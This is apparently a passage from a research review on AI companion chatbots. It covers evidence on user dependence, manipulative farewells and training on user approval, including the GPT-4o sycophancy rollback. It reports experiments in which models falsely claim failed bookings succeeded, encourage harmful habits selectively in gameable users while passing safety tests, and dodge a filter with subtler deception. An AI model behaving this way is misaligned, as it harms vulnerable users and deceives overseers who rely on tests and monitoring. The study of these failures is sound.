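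Outsiders have fewer options because they can't change the instructions or restore old weights. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* studies a related problem, chatbots that steer customers toward a hidden aim of the business that runs them. Its researchers built 15 models to test whether an auditor can detect such an aim from the replies alone. A similar collection could be built of companions that differ only in how they came to resist a goodbye. Researchers could also use the conversations and labels Chai released in 2023 to retrain its reward model, then have it score two replies to the same "good night", one that wishes the user a good sleep and one that promises a secret. If the model consistently scored the secret higher, that would show that Chai's labels favored such hooks, but not that today's app sends them for that reason.

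Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in 200 attempts, so its true rate in short chats of this kind is probably below 1.5%. This shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. De Freitas's team takes the result as evidence that an app designed for wellbeing behaves differently from one designed for retention. But Flourish may also have used a different model, a calmer persona, an explicit rule about goodbyes or a filter that blocks clingy replies, and any one of these could explain the result.

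## Does using a companion cause dependence?

The farewell experiments measured what people did over the next few minutes, but dependence develops over weeks or months and can have several causes. Suppose a man talks to a companion for three hours every night and keeps failing to cut down. He may have been lonely and prone to such habits before he installed the app. The conversations themselves may have made him dependent, as any pleasant company that is always available might. Or the developer's efforts to prolong conversations may have made a harmless pastime hard to stop.

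Each explanation needs a different kind of study, and a single survey of current users can't test any of them. To learn whether people prone to dependence are drawn to companions, researchers have to measure people before they start using one. To learn whether use makes people dependent, they have to randomly assign some people to use a companion and others to go without. To learn whether designing for engagement makes dependence worse, they have to randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot.

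### What the questionnaires measure

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the four scales used in a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

| Scale | What it covers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated, however many people one sees | 1–4 |
| Socialization | Contact with family and friends | 0–5 |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at being separated from the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it | 1–5 |
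| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that harms health or social life | 1–5 |

Only the problematic-use scale covers both compulsion and harm. Studies of companions most often measure loneliness, but that isn't a measure of dependence, because a chatbot could relieve someone's loneliness every evening and they could still become dependent on it.

Addiction researchers use a longer list. Shen and colleagues compared their Reddit posts with six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed for behavioral addictions:

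- **Salience:** the activity dominates a person's thoughts.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to change how they feel.
- **Tolerance:** the person needs more of it for the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** the person feels bad without it.
- **Conflict:** it interferes with the rest of the person's life.
- **Relapse:** attempts to cut down fail.

Someone absorbed in a good novel also shows salience and mood modification, so those two are weak evidence of dependence. Conflict and relapse are much closer to dependence in the ordinary sense. Researchers have no agreed definition of chatbot addiction, and some critics reject the concept because they see too little evidence that chatbot use impairs people's lives. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, a possible model, normally requires a pattern that lasts twelve months, and none of the trials described below lasted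 longer than six weeks.

### What dependence looks like in posts and transcripts

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance, overreliance and relational harm. Reliance means turning to a chatbot for emotional support, which may do no harm. It becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the user's own judgment. Relational harm is the result of overreliance. Asking a companion for comfort after a bad day is reliance. Refusing to discuss the day with anyone else would be a sign of overreliance, and losing a friend because of it would be relational harm.

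They applied these definitions to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. At least one behavior linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations, so overreliance often occurred without visible harm. However, a transcript shows harm only if the user mentions it, and a student whose grades are slipping may not tell the chatbot.

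Many of the chat histories were also too short to show a habit forming. Half of the 63 people whose files had usable dates had a history of about two and a half hours or less. The researchers excluded transcripts that were only role-play, because a character's words may not reflect the user's feelings. This exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves out the kind of use that Shen and colleagues found most often in accounts of addiction.

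In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts to study teenagers' experiences with companions. The posters described using companions for comfort, to explore their identity and to rehearse difficult conversations. They also described losing interest in other people, falling behind at school and struggling to stop. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation, which matches what Replika's adult users reported.

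These posts can't show how common dependence is, because of how the researchers selected them. Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums and scored them on keywords, with extra points for combinations such as attachment and distress. They then used a language model to estimate from the text whether each writer was between 13 and 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers. The researchers also instructed the model to prioritize dependence and difficulty stopping when it picked out quotations.

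Shen and colleagues likewise searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and took the most popular comments under each post. Both collections might look similar whether one user in ten or one in ten thousand was dependent. Nguyen and colleagues did not select by keyword, but only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their chats. The others may have been less attached to their companions, or more embarrassed about what they had written.

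### Who uses companions most?

Most lonely Replika users said they were lonely before they started using the app, and other evidence also suggests that some people's difficulties predate their chatbot use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who had previously used companion chatbots were more dependent on the trial's chatbot at the end of the month than people who had not. People who tend to attach strongly to others were lonelier at the end of the month.

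Only some companion users are isolated. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 active users of Character.AI, and 59.5% of them were in a romantic relationship. Because the study questioned people only once, it can't show whether unhappy people use companions more or companions make people unhappy.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 (37%) answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using the app. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to have kept using them. They also used them more for company a year later. People one standard deviation higher in intensity at the start were, on average, about a third of a standard deviation higher in companionship use (standardized β = 0.32).

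Chatbot use at the start of the study did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers controlled for initial well-being and use at the second survey (the coefficient for intensity was −0.03 and not significant). People who used chatbots heavily at the time of the second survey tended to have lower well-being. Heavy users spent less time with people in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (β = 0.14). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company.

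Chatbot use may lower well-being by reducing time with people, but the data on current use, time with people and final well-being all come from the same survey. A divorce, for example, could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. The link is also small. Multiplying the two coefficients gives −0.024, so someone one standard deviation higher in intensity of use would be only about a fortieth of a standard deviation lower in well-being by this route.

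### Short-term relief from loneliness

The experiments most favorable to companions measure how people feel soon after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt before and after talking to a companion, both in a single session and in a longer study. To test whether feeling heard explained the relief, they compared a full companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot. In a last experiment, they asked about loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking twice had led participants to report a change, and again found that the companion reduced loneliness.

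*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a study in which people texted daily with either a companion or a randomly assigned peer. Texting with the peer reduced loneliness more. The study's design favored the peer, because participants had briefly met in person first and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

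Relief after a conversation is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence against dependence. Shen and colleagues describe a theory in which an activity becomes addictive partly because it removes an unpleasant feeling. If loneliness returns an hour later, someone who felt that relief has a reason to open the app again. The main question is whether people are less lonely after several weeks, including when they aren't chatting.

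The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Flourish, the wellness app that never tried to keep users from leaving in De Freitas's audit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) compared students with and without the app over six weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among those with the app. The researchers included everyone in the analysis, however little they had used the app, so the result doesn't depend on the people who liked it most. Participants used Flourish an average of 3.5 days a week, although the study required only two.

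*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial of a conventional companion in which participants either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for 21 days. Word games are a useful comparison because they also give people a daily routine and a sense of taking part in something. The surveys covered loneliness, self-esteem and social health, but the listed outcomes don't include a scale of dependence. A study of this kind could find that a companion helps people without detecting that some of them struggle to stop using it.

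### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues measured dependence in 981 adults, whom they asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

At the end of the month, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it, socialized less and showed more problematic use. The coefficient was largest for emotional dependence (0.10), followed by socialization (−0.05), problematic use (0.04) and loneliness (0.03). The researchers adjusted for each person's score at the start, so worse starting scores among the heaviest users can't by themselves explain the result.

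But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum. Someone who lost a job in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more, and a score from the start of the month would not reflect that. The link between time and harm is therefore only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial. The starting scores for dependence and problematic use also came after a week of chatting, so the analysis missed any change in that week.

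The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also reported differences between the groups. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time. This comparison is misleading because the voices themselves made people talk longer:

| Version | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |

Six minutes a day was normal for people using the engaging voice but well above average for people using text. Adjusting for time therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who may differ in other ways. This partly undoes the random assignment, which had made the groups comparable.

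The revised abstract, on MIT's page for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, no longer includes these differences. It reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, and says that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. The engaging voice, the closest thing in the trial to a design meant to keep people talking, raised daily use by about 40% compared with text, without a detectable rise in dependence.

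That doesn't rule out harm from such designs, because participants used the chatbot so little. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, under half of the 70 to 80 minutes that Character.AI reported for its average user. After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but all of them had a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

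### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, supplied the missing comparison by taking AI assistants away from existing users. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Software blocked more than thirty assistants during that time.

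Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The published p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 participants answered that survey.

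Expectation alone doesn't easily explain the drop in loneliness. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who give up a technology may expect to feel better, but the break had no significant effect on their mood or general well-being. A more likely reason is that some of them turned to other people. In 7.7% of the written answers from the fourteen-day group, participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. Another 42.3% described little or no change in their social lives.

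Work and other productive tasks were the most frequent use for 84.4% of these users, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations, so they were not companion users in the usual sense. If the effect is real, a chatbot can reduce contact with people even without a persona designed for attachment, by answering questions that would otherwise have started a conversation with another person.

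The trial is weaker evidence about dependence. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in problematic use at the later survey, and the effect on loneliness was no larger for people who used AI more each day. Participants didn't feel worse during the break, as people in withdrawal would. But the researchers accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who found the idea unbearable.

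### Does a warmer chatbot make people more attached?

The most direct evidence about design comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, through humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. All versions used the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. As it wrote, the researchers added a fixed pattern of numbers v, called a steering vector, to its internal state h:

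h′ = h + λv

At λ = 1 the chatbot was warmest, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. An instruction to be warm could have had a similar effect, but the vector allowed finer adjustments, and users couldn't override it through conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Because the schedule set how long people chatted, heavy users couldn't distort the comparison as they had in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). The first four rows are in points on 100-point scales, and the last two are in standard deviations.

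| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Warmth also made people about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and Kirk and colleagues used this sadness as their main measure of attachment. So users liked the warm chatbot more and became more attached to it, but were no healthier. The narrow intervals in the last two rows make a sizable average benefit or harm over four weeks unlikely.

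Liking and attachment also diverged over time. Users found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew in every group, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues borrow the distinction between wanting and liking from addiction research, where a person can keep wanting something while liking it less.

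They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern, which they call a signal of dependency formation. They sorted people into four profiles according to whether wanting and liking had each gone up or down. If the ratings had fluctuated at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in each profile, so the 23% means little by itself. Comparing warm and cold chatbots is more informative, because random fluctuation would affect both groups alike. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, or one extra case for every 23 people. When people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

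The researchers also randomized whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Users clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on their attachment. The full memory that Replika sells may take longer than four weeks to show its value. The conversation topic mattered more. Discussing emotional subjects rather than politics increased reliance by 8.61 points (6.35 to 10.87) and slightly worsened emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11).

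Attachment peaked at moderate warmth (λ of about 0.5), and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.28. A company tuning a persona for engagement would therefore have reason to stop well short of constant declarations of love, and the result might look harmless to an outsider.

### Do engagement-optimized chatbots predictably produce dependence?

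In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that growing reliance is a foreseeable result of how companies design chatbots. Over six months, they used interviews, diaries and group discussions to study 18 Americans who already used general assistants for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved to personal ones. One couldn't remember when this began and noticed it only after an upsetting conversation. According to the researchers, the chatbots then deepened the reliance by always answering, usually agreeing and rarely suggesting that users stop, while the companies had none of a therapist's duties.

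The interviews also suggest that people may rely on chatbots because they lack other support. Participants had lost their insurance, couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. A remote worker with few contacts used the chatbot Claude as a "pseudo friend". People in that position might rely on any patient, nonjudgmental chatbot, whatever its maker had optimized it for. Vecchione and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of other support may explain apparent overreliance. The study had no comparison group and no participants who used a differently designed chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of a chatbot's design from the effect of lacking support.

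The argument has three steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that companies can train a chatbot to hold people's attention, which Chai's live tests demonstrated. The second is that a more appealing chatbot makes people more attached. Kirk and colleagues support this with a randomized trial, though they varied the chatbot's warmth rather than training it on engagement. The third is that attachment and heavy use then damage people's lives. For companion apps, the evidence for this step consists of correlations, users' own accounts, and pending or settled lawsuits. None of the trials randomly assigned people to different hours of daily use, which would be hard to justify if the researchers expected it to harm them.

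Defenders of companions have a similar gap in their evidence. The experiments show that a conversation relieves loneliness for a while, and the Flourish trial suggests that the benefit can last for weeks when the app is built for well-being. None of these studies shows that an app built for long sessions has the same effect.

Averages could also hide serious harm to a few people. If ten of the 981 participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had become severely dependent and risen by two points on the five-point scale, the average would have risen by only 0.02. To detect such harm reliably, a study would have to recruit people at risk or be many times larger. Most of the trials recruited adults, so they provide little evidence about the teenagers in the lawsuits.

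A break like the one Zhao and colleagues organized could test companion users for dependence more directly, because it would show who finds it hard to stop. Researchers could offer Character.AI or Replika users money to stay away for two weeks, and record who accepts, who goes back early, and how everyone sleeps and feels during that time. The experiment would also have to follow the people who refuse any reasonable sum, because they would be the most important to understand.

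## Language models trained on user approval: an experiment and the GPT-4o update

Most companies that run companion apps don't disclose how they train their chatbots, so outsiders rarely know which of the chatbots' habits came from rewards used in training. Two better-documented cases involve rewards for approval, which are based on whether a user liked a reply rather than whether the user answered it, as Chai's continuation label recorded. In 2024, researchers trained language models to please simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, then withdrew it within days because the chatbot flattered people.

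Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, meaning that a model puts agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy or the user's interest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how such models can exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" to make their answers look better without improving them.

### Training a model to please simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. They used other language models to play the users and set up four kinds of conversation in which a user might reward a bad reply.

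| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | News that the booking worked, though the booking tool always fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after going ahead | Leave out the risks |
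| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Training went in rounds:

1. The model had 160 conversations.
2. The simulated user rated each of the model's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The ten conversations with the highest scores counted as thumbs up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs down. The researchers discarded the rest, since real users seldom vote.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) changed the model's weights to make the replies in the ten best conversations more likely and those in the ten worst less likely.

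KTO suits this kind of data because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, not the pairs of replies needed for the method Chai adopted in 2024.

The therapy and political conversations had only one reply from the model, so the reward covered one turn. Booking and advice conversations could have two, and both replies then received credit for the whole conversation. This matters most for advice, because the user acts between the two replies. Suppose someone asks whether to try online bingo. If the model advises caution, the user rates that reply 7, doesn't play, and rates the next reply 6. If the model encourages the user to play, the user rates that reply 6, enjoys the game, and rates the next reply 9. A one-turn reward would favor the cautious reply, but the average over the conversation favors the encouraging one, at 7.5 against 6.5.

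A multi-turn objective could favor the better reply in the case of Chai's cliffhangers, but here it favors the worse one, because it also rewards a chatbot for changing people's behavior in ways that lead to higher ratings later. An objective that covers more turns is safer only if the later ratings reflect the user's interests.

Williams and colleagues describe a conversation's score as the sum of its ratings in one appendix and as their average in another. A sum would also reward the model for getting the user to continue to a second turn, much as CPS would. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with one or two turns. The experiment therefore can't show how a companion chatbot would behave if it were trained on a reward covering months of conversation.

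The original model behaved acceptably in nearly all conversations, apart from some in which users asked for advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem says she is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her on how to avoid getting caught. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the problem wasn't limited to Llama.

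Nobody told the models to manipulate anyone. Their replies vary by chance, and if a slightly more indulgent one gets a better rating, KTO makes indulgent replies more likely. The next round of training then starts from a more indulgent model.

### Singling out the users who reward harm

Many people who confide a gambling problem would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran a further experiment that mixed two kinds of therapy users. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that supported their harmful habits, and the others did not. Before each conversation, the model received notes about the user, like those a chatbot with memory might keep.

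Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving high ratings, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy maximizes ratings because it pleases both groups.

The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Since this might have made them too easy to identify, the researchers also tried other clues, with gameable users making up half the population. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color. The model learned to encourage harm in people who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that calling users gullible may have made the model more careful with them. In another version, nothing distinguished the users beforehand, so the model had to rely on what they said. It behaved harmfully in 75%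 of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Selective harm of this kind is hard to find by sampling. Suppose a chatbot with a million users gives harmful replies to 2% of them, or 20,000 people. A safety team that reads 100 random conversations should expect to see two harmful ones, which might look like ordinary mistakes, and has a 13% chance of seeing none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

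Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no better at revealing the harm. The most harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from it. The models' written reasoning was also a poor warning sign, because a trained model allowed to reason before replying nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user.

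### Safeguards that helped, failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety training to every round. It did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard worked.

Filtering the training data worked better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, regardless of the user's feedback. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, including one that judged replies against written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Most versions reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best.

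In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had gone through, but the model learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather there. The user would eventually discover a false confirmation but might never suspect a remark about the weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from the remaining borderline cases. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can let through many replies that each lean slightly in the same direction.

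### Eleven more models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) extended the experiment to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted the therapy, advice and political conversations so that each type had equal numbers of gameable and other users, then measured how much more harmfully a model treated the gameable ones.

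Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy conversations (a correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting), but more in conversations about advice (0.81) and politics (0.72). The protection in therapy came from safety training. Two seven-billion-parameter models without this training did about as badly in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models.

To explain the reversal, the researchers changed the advice conversations step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and greater harm. Larger models became clearly safer only after the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they also seem better at noticing from users' tone that they want validation.

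This is relevant to companion apps, where the chatbot usually plays a friend or lover and users reveal their needs in how they write. In both respects, the apps are closer to the advice conversations than to therapy. Applying the result to these apps is an inference from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

The training algorithm may matter too. Under KTO, a rare harmful reply can enter the training data if it scores among the ten best of 160. Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimization, the method Chai adopted in 2025, which compares several replies to the same message. They argue that the method mainly reinforces what a model already writes fairly often, so earlier safety training gives some protection. But they couldn't predict the outcome from a model's behavior before training. Three models of different sizes showed no targeting at the start, yet one ended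 up worse than the smallest models in its family.

They also examined which features of a reply went with high ratings. In therapy and advice, asking the user a question raised the rating and recommending a professional lowered it. A company could therefore end up with a chatbot that asks more questions and refers fewer people to professionals, even if the company never rewarded long conversations. However, the ratings came from a language model, and a second model often gave different ratings.

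Neither study trained a model on feedback from real people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conversations are unrealistic, such as those in which risky behavior reliably leads to a good experience. They aimed to show that targeted manipulation can arise, not to estimate how often it does.

The paper suggests that Chai's engagement training could have caused the harmful replies in screenshots published by Vice, which it says resemble those of the experiment's models. The timing allows this, but the Chai model's training on fiction could also explain the replies. Chai also rewarded continued conversation, whereas the experiment rewarded approval.

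### How users' votes entered ChatGPT's training

GPT-4o answered most people's messages in ChatGPT in early 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for replies that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. For the April update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

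OpenAI has not published the rewards or their weights, but a made-up example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose that a user shares a bad business plan, and that training combines two scores:

total = (1 − w) × main reward + w × approval

| Reply | Main reward | Approval | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattery | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

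When approval counts for 20% of the total reward, training favors honest criticism. At 40% it favors flattery, even though the main reward still counts for more. The switch comes at one third, so a company that raised approval's weight gradually might see little change before that point and a large change after it.

OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes these votes useful. Chai's low star ratings were useful in the same way. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people may give it when the chatbot answers correctly or when it compliments them.

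The votes may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI says the update's changes may have caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial individually. It has not published a comparison with a version trained without the votes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from 29 April 2025, OpenAI describes teaching its models with such votes as if this were normal practice, so earlier versions may also have learned from them in some form.

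### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the favorable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

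Those numbers were not an independent check on the model, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn better votes. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. Chai's short tests had the same weakness.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

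OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update, but only if someone had judged those vague doubts serious enough to block it.

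Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts thought the problem affected the whole industry and that fixing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### The role of return visits

OpenAI's own account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but doesn't report what they showed for this update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company by April 2025. Four employees said that users of the new version, known internally as HH, preferred its responses and were more likely to return each day.

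The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH. One member said it felt off, and the article describes it as too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries conclude that performance metrics outweighed the team's objection. OpenAI agrees that positive signals from users were decisive, so only the specific role of users returning daily depends on the employees' accounts.

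User votes changed HH's weights during training, while return visits helped the team choose among finished candidates. Neither account shows that OpenAI trained the model directly on whether people came back or kept talking. But choosing the candidate with the best return rate can still favor whichever of the model's habits bring people back, as Chai's choice among four drafts did, even if nobody knows which habits they are.

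OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying the company tracks return visits because they are a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. That is often true of an assistant, but people may also return because a chatbot agrees with them, and the return rate doesn't show why they came back.

The problem continued after the rollback, which restored a version from late March called GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was the main version for only a few days, so it can't account for all the crises. Individual cases also can't show how many would have happened without the chatbot.

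In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. With that goal, OpenAI still had a reason to prefer a version that people came back to. But it had added safeguards by then, including reminders to take a break, so the goal isn't evidence that it had returned to its old methods.

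### When approval and continued conversation conflict

Replies that get a thumbs-up often also get a further message, but some get only one of the two. The table gives the likely reactions to some imagined replies.

| Reply | Likely vote | Does the user write back? |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes a tired user good night | Up | No |
| Falsely confirms a booking | Up, until the user finds out | No |
| Admits that the booking failed | Down | Yes, to try again |
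| Insults the user | Down | Perhaps, to protest |
| Tells the user they were right in a quarrel | Up | Often |

Rewarding a chatbot for user approval would discourage the insult but not the good night, so it would probably produce fewer clingy farewells than rewarding it for continued conversation. It would also encourage the false booking, which rewarding continued conversation would not. Neither reward would discourage the chatbot from taking the user's side in every quarrel.

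Sycophancy may also bring people back to a chatbot. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right, less willing to apologize, and more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. The last finding concerns intentions rather than actual visits, but it fits what OpenAI's employees said about HH. A company that trains a model on user approval could therefore increase engagement without aiming to.

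The GPT-4o update is better evidence about real products than the simulations, because it involved millions of people and OpenAI blamed the training. But it doesn't show how any companion app trains its chatbot. Replika has not disclosed how much users' votes count in training, and Character.AI's use of ratings is unknown.

A companion app's maker might also notice the problem later than OpenAI did. ChatGPT's users complained because they expected useful answers and got compliments. Someone who has chosen a chatbot that plays a devoted partner expects compliments, and a tester checking whether the persona is convincing might approve of the compliments too.

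### The end of GPT-4o

When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many people protested that it brought the model back for paying users. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the removal. According to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, more than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion. Like the Replika forum posts, these posts can't show how common such feelings were.

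OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice. It said only about 0.1% of users still used the model, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since free users had lost access months earlier. Of the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite, 0.1% would be 800,000 people. One Reddit user called GPT-4o a creative partner and said it had renewed their will to live. A petition to keep it gathered more than 20,000 signatures.

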